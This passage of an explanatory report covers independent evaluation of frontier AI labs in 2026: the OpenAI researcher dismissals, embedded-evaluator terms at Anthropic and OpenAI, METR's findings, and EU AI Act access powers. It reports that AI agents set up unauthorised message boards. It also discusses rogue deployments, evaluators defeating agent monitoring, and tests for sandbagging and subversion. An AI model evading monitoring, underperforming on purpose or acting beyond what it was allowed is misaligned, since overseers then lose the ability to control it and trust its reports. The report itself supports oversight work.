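This unusually frank admission doesn't show that OpenAI asked for a gentler report, and some of the edits probably improved a text written in a hurry. But the investigators don't say which judgment calls were affected, so a reader can't tell whether a criticism became milder or moved to a less prominent place. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it reported that it had softened no wording because of OpenAI's review, but the investigators make no equivalent claim here.

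Some readers blamed the terms, which one commenter under the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called "extremely restrictive." The commenter wanted the kind of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, through legislation if necessary. The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Both views seem defensible, because OpenAI gave outsiders more access than most evaluators had ever received but could have ended it at any point.

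### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for the investigators. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the background. Over the summer, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Safety researchers rely on the written steps to catch misbehaviour. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says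 he shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Greenblatt was therefore both an investigator inside OpenAI and an outside advocate on a sensitive question of model design that summer. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property.

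On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The team found on the phones that some of the three had set messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

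OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that firing them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published the day before. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

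All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice |
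| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it at once and shared it with nobody |

In their letter, quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers also say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Wang's case is particularly hard to understand because OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself.

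The leaked story concerned the subject Balesni and Korbak had been campaigning about, which gave OpenAI a reason to suspect them and gives outsiders a reason to suspect retaliation. Nobody has published what the researchers shared, so the public can't tell which explanation is right. The disappearing messages don't settle the question. Korbak is right that security-minded people often use them, but they also prevent a company from checking what its staff told an outsider during a confidential inquiry.

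There is some evidence against the retaliation theory. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was glad he could say so, which suggests that OpenAI had tolerated his open criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this post on his blog, thezvi, is sympathetic to the researchers but accepts that OpenAI could have good reasons for the firings and legal, ethical or practical reasons not to disclose them.

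OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, so the security team may have been more suspicious than usual.

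### OpenAI's earlier controls on staff speech

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claimed that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

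According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for, and this made the company look worse. OpenAI may have decided to say less next time. If so, its silence in 2026 is weak evidence about its case, because it would have stayed silent whether the case was strong or weak.

The other earlier control applied to people who were leaving. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. The reason became public in May, when Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and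 that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, OpenAI said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the promise had been mutual.

Those agreements were much harder to defend than the policies at issue in 2026, because they restricted criticism even when it revealed nothing confidential and attached a large financial penalty to it. Technology companies normally forbid employees to give trade secrets to outsiders. Such a rule restricts speech more widely if employees can't tell what it covers, and the dismissed researchers say this has now happened.

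### Whether the dismissals have made staff more cautious

The researchers claim that the dismissals have made OpenAI employees afraid to speak to outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that he and the others were hearing this from former colleagues. Wang fears that employees won't tell auditors "what's really going on". Two people who had left OpenAI earlier made similar criticisms, including that the company gives vague explanations and waits for people to forget.

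This testimony should be taken seriously, since people who are afraid to speak rarely say so under their own names. But it is second-hand and comes from people in a bitter dispute with the company. Mowshowitz observed that current staff had not commented. They might be afraid, or might not want to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public. METR could know whether its contacts had become less forthcoming, but it declined to comment to NPR.

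No public evidence so far shows that behaviour has changed. Over three visits, Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. If later evaluators reported that staff had refused interviews, or would only talk with a manager present, that would suggest a change. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened, as METR was among four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

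The rules for those evaluators will make any effect of fear harder to measure. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts staff at Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator who hears from few employees under such rules won't know whether the others stayed silent because they were afraid or because they weren't on the list.

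### The case for a single approved channel

OpenAI has not set out a full argument for making staff use approved channels, but its statements and the events of the summer suggest a fairly strong one. The design of a frontier model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and a few sentences in a chat could reveal it. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it offered METR employee-like access. It encouraged staff to share information but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. A single channel also leaves a record that can clear an employee later accused of leaking. Korbak would be in a stronger position today if all his messages to Greenblatt were on OpenAI's Slack.

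Approved channels can also improve the evidence. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, so an evaluator who publishes the engineer's casual remark could mislead people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a term that presumably exists partly for this reason. Apollo cannot publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

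The main objection is that the company controls the channel and has an interest in what passes through it. An employee who thinks management is downplaying a problem is unlikely to say so in a conversation that management can read. Whistleblower laws may protect someone who reports a serious danger to the authorities, but evaluators mostly need more ordinary help, such as an engineer telling them they are looking at the wrong dataset. The channel worked reasonably well in the Hugging Face inquiry. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation. In its review, OpenAI left in both this remark and the one about training agents to collaborate.

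The two sides may be closer on this than the dispute suggests. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations", not to allow unrestricted contact with outsiders. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would require OpenAI to give up very little secrecy. They could name the approved apps, list the subjects that are off limits, and say whether an employee may speak to an evaluator without a manager reading the conversation.

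## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, often for weeks or months, with some of an employee's access. By contrast, the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack were visitors at OpenAI, and their access ended when their visits did. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, and both had announced terms by mid-November.

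*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reasons for having evaluators work inside AI companies. The paper comes mostly from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and has the same lead author as the three-level scale of access. Tests through an ordinary connection to a model can't show how the company uses that model internally, including whether it would notice one of its own AI agents copying files it shouldn't touch. An evaluator on site can examine the monitoring system, question the engineer who runs it and follow up anything odd. Sensitive records also don't have to leave the premises. The drawback for the developer is that the evaluator may come across secrets unrelated to the assessment.

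### The pilots

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could disclose. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

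The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier contracts. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But a company could silently leave the pilot before it approved the release of its information. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and then left.

METR is open about how much the pilot depended on goodwill. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important enough, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that wasn't very relevant and that it couldn't solidly defend. A commenter on the report's Substack version wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring, but after the summer's incidents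 the companies had a greater need for an outsider who could vouch for them.

A METR staff member was the first evaluator to work inside a company's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, this person spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, and said they expected more transparency in future.

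### The promises of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same, because such evaluators could verify that developers were following their stated safety practices. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

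The promises also covered publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported. OpenAI added at the time that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. Given these conditions, it's a little unfair to treat every later limit as a retreat, although a narrow scope agreed in advance fits badly with access like an employee's.

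At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page text, but the text includes no instructions for carrying it out, so a company could probably claim to have met this measure with almost any serious outside review.

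Evaluators had meanwhile set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The letter was much more specific than the accord about what makes an evaluation independent, but no company had to accept it.

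### The argument over who controls publication

The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous than the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such bar can apply only to individuals, not organisations.

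By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic would keep the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Anthropic therefore denied the claim only in part, at most, and confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some evaluators' reports.

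OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot with METR and Redwood did not fit that description, because the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it intended to offer from then on.

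Some of these demands are ordinary in business. Technology companies usually forbid contractors to publish confidential information without consent, and a contract Reuters had seen between an AI company and an evaluator allowed the company to impose the same restriction. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, countered that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

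### Anthropic's terms

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

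Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. In a statement carried by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, though a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors.

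METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face. Restricting new evaluators at first makes some sense, since Anthropic can't know in advance how carefully they handle secrets. But it also means that an evaluator has to please Anthropic before it is allowed to criticise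 the company freely.

The position of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is less certain. In September, Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, to evaluate models, test them adversarially and check whether they behave as intended. The rules on access and reporting were still under discussion at the time. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited rights.

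The obvious objection to this choice is Accenture's commercial ties. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust AI products and when it has good relations with the companies that make them. Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, might therefore soften a damaging report without anyone at Anthropic asking it to. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. Publishing Faculty's contract and the value of Accenture's other business with Anthropic would answer the objection better than that general assurance.

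### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows what evaluators can produce with deep access, and how little of it may reach the public. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes much of the text, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces it in German.

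METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The central estimate rests heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

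METR thought Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, though other causes had likely mattered a great deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training did not explain the acceleration. Part of the evidence came from staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR warns that such reports are hard to interpret. If people really were 12 times as productive but the company was moving only twice as fast, something other than their working speed must have been holding progress back.

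METR's third conclusion was that still faster acceleration was a significant risk, because it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR was not confident in this view, since its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Anthropic had also refused a small number of requests for information that it considered too sensitive, and METR's roughly 15 interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics. Either gap could have caused METR to miss a bottleneck.

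The access was otherwise very good. METR saw scores for unreleased models, years of data on training efficiency, compute figures, internal surveys and records of how much code people and agents had written. It also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers whom it believed to be the company's best informed on the subject.

In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its results depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

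Readers can check some of METR's three conclusions much more easily than others. The first is the easiest, because METR published the estimated growth in scores and its uncertainty. But the case for a lasting acceleration depends on scores for models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. thezvi points out that with the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The cause of the acceleration is harder to check, because readers can see the survey results but little of what METR used to interpret them. On the bottlenecks, readers mostly have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

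METR says much the same about its own report. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers who see only the conclusion therefore lose more than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

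Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR had described.

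The roadmap argument is good, and people worried about acceleration should probably find it more persuasive than most. But it applies to nearly all strong evidence on the subject, because the more convincingly a document explained what was speeding up AI research, the more reason a company would have to hide it. Anthropic also had a financial interest in protecting its methods, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. One way around the problem is to let a few more people see the full text. For example, a second evaluator could test METR's reading under the same confidentiality, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

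More people may need to see it because one of Anthropic's safety commitments could depend on the answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

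METR did publish one finding that was awkward for Anthropic. After reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other non-public data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established that from outside, and Anthropic let METR say it weeks before the share sale. This is probably the best evidence so far that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can still contradict it in public.

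McCandlish also said this project had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The project's broad redaction right is therefore distinct from the narrower one Anthropic announced on 15 October.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, as the first phase of a longer programme. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length on his blog, thezvi.

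Apollo's task is described in the most detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. It can examine code, training data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models. But this access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

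METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and study saved checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this project is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

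Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. They plan a second phase of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but work that mainly helps a company train its models is different from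 checking the company on the public's behalf.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. A stricter rule applies to what staff say, which Apollo can publish only with an attestation or its own proof.

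Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this, and publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the system's logs and publish on that basis. But the logs might fall outside the agreed period, or OpenAI might withhold them. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and how this limited its conclusions.

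The rule helps keep mistaken remarks out of a report, but its risks fall mainly on the engineer, because Apollo presumably can't ask for an attestation without telling OpenAI what it heard. Because the list of approved employees is short, OpenAI could often guess who had said it. An employee who saw how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October might decide not to mention the monitoring system.

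### The two companies compared

| Point of control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Six people from METR at the highest tier; SecureBio at the lowest; Faculty's terms unsettled in October. Anthropic chooses | Apollo (six people), Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI chooses |
| How deep they see | For METR, internal systems much as its own risk assessors see them, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Models, code and records relevant to each agreed question; no internal Slack |
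| How long they have | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned |
| What they may publish | METR needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. First-tier evaluators need approval | Apollo controls its conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect. Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
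| Which staff may speak | Anthropic encourages staff to share with METR | Apollo can talk to approved staff; OpenAI joins the loop for others, and statements need attestation or independent proof |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. thezvi reports that all three dismissed safety researchers regard the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access during his last week at the company.

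OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about access under the current terms. An employee on a safety team can read what colleagues are discussing, ask a stranger in another department a question, and pursue a problem nobody anticipated. Apollo can do little of this without OpenAI's agreement. METR comes closest to an employee's access because it can follow its own leads, but only within a single training run. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although the work planned for Transluce in 2027 would come close to doing so. OpenAI could still keep the pledge in a later phase.

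The pledge of editorial independence has held up better. Apollo writes its own conclusions, OpenAI can't suppress them for being unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when a redaction weakens the case. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot, but Transluce is barred from publishing results for internal-only models, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

Anthropic does better on access, at least for METR. Its standard of rough equality with internal risk assessors is close to what employee-like access should mean. But the exclusion of model architecture matters, because an evaluator who can't learn about architecture would have trouble warning anyone that the company was adopting a design that lets a model reason while writing down less of its thinking. The dispute inside OpenAI over the summer was partly about new designs of this kind.

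Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and he made no exception for newcomers. Anthropic meets that standard for METR but not for SecureBio, because first-tier evaluators need its permission to publish. METR's freedom to publish has also had little testing. Anthropic's November redactions covered far more than the categories it listed in October. Because it thinks so much of its data could guide competitors, it may find it difficult to keep to a narrow definition of what can be redacted.

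The seven design questions in Charnock and colleagues make a more demanding yardstick, since they describe what would be worth having and not just what the companies promised:

1. *What evaluators examine.* The paper asks for at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. METR's remit at Anthropic, which covers risks, incidents and practices, is broad enough for all three. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on alignment, with some work on monitoring, and none of them focuses on security controls.
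2. *How they gather information.* Evaluators should have the same access as internal staff who do similar work, and the developer should give a specific reason for any refusal. Anthropic roughly meets the first part for METR. OpenAI instead starts from an agreed scope and adds what each question needs.
3. *How long they stay.* The paper wants continuous assessment, with repeated reviews of flexible length as a stopgap. Anthropic's promise fits this. OpenAI's pilots have fixed lengths.
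4. *When assessments happen.* A serious incident should trigger a targeted investigation. METR could presumably turn to a new incident at Anthropic because it is already there and may report on incidents. Apollo would need OpenAI to agree to a new question.
5. *What terms govern the work.* These should settle access, security, legal protection and the evaluator's independence in advance. Both companies still pick their own evaluators.
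6. *What the public learns.* The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with evidence, and a narrow right of redaction. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the pace, but OpenAI can remove the supporting evidence. Anthropic's October terms look closer to the recommendation than its conduct in November.
7. *Where serious concerns go.* A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and unresolved problems should go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government. Both companies have been much clearer about publication than about this.

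A simpler standard is Apollo's own principle that outsiders should get what the developer's testers had, unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo accepted less than that at OpenAI, where the two must agree on the models, periods and questions before Apollo can examine anything. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the principle, but they exclude architecture entirely and don't require Anthropic to show that METR doesn't need it.

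Apollo was probably sensible to accept the deal, since it will learn more from four months with training records than from a week with a finished model. But its acceptance also shows how little an evaluator can insist on when the developer can offer the place to another evaluator or to no one.

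## Access and disclosure required by law in Europe and the United States

Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic work on terms that the companies accepted. If a company refuses, an outsider can examine it only under a law that compels the company to cooperate. The European Union has such a law, but it gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and gives independent researchers and reporters almost no direct access.

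### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models on the European market and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety rules say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties. Companies had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission, acting through its AI Office, could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026.

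The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91 of the Act, is to request information. It can ask for the documents a company must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the company "shall supply" the information.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The article mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, provides for much broader access, which may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also tell the company to switch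 off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it.

If the AI Office suspected that a model was deliberately scoring low on tests, it could first request the developer's test records. If those were inconclusive, it could demand the model's weights and retrain the model to see whether its scores rose sharply.

On paper, this is deeper access than either company has given its embedded evaluators, since even METR can't learn about the architecture of Anthropic's models. Articles 91 and 92 cover documents, information and models, but they don't mention interviews with staff, which were an important source for both METR and the Hugging Face investigators.

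The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. It can pick them from a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent specialists. The implementing regulation requires it to consider any contract an expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months when judging that expert's independence. This is sensible, but it could count against experienced groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The regulation doesn't exclude them automatically, so the Commission will have to weigh their skill against any lack of independence.

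After a bad result, Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards, restrict sales of a model, or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Under Article 101, a company that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

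The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that informal technical dialogue remains its "first tool of choice", and that it may use its enforcement powers where dialogue is not sufficient. It may also have too few staff to do many in-depth evaluations. Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafting experts had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone.

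### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Its clause on outside testing, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, commits signatories to ensuring that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the companies' own evaluations.

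The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A company needs no external evaluator if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exception avoids repeating the same tests for every minor update. The second is easier to abuse, because a company that offers poor terms or very little time will find fewer willing evaluators.

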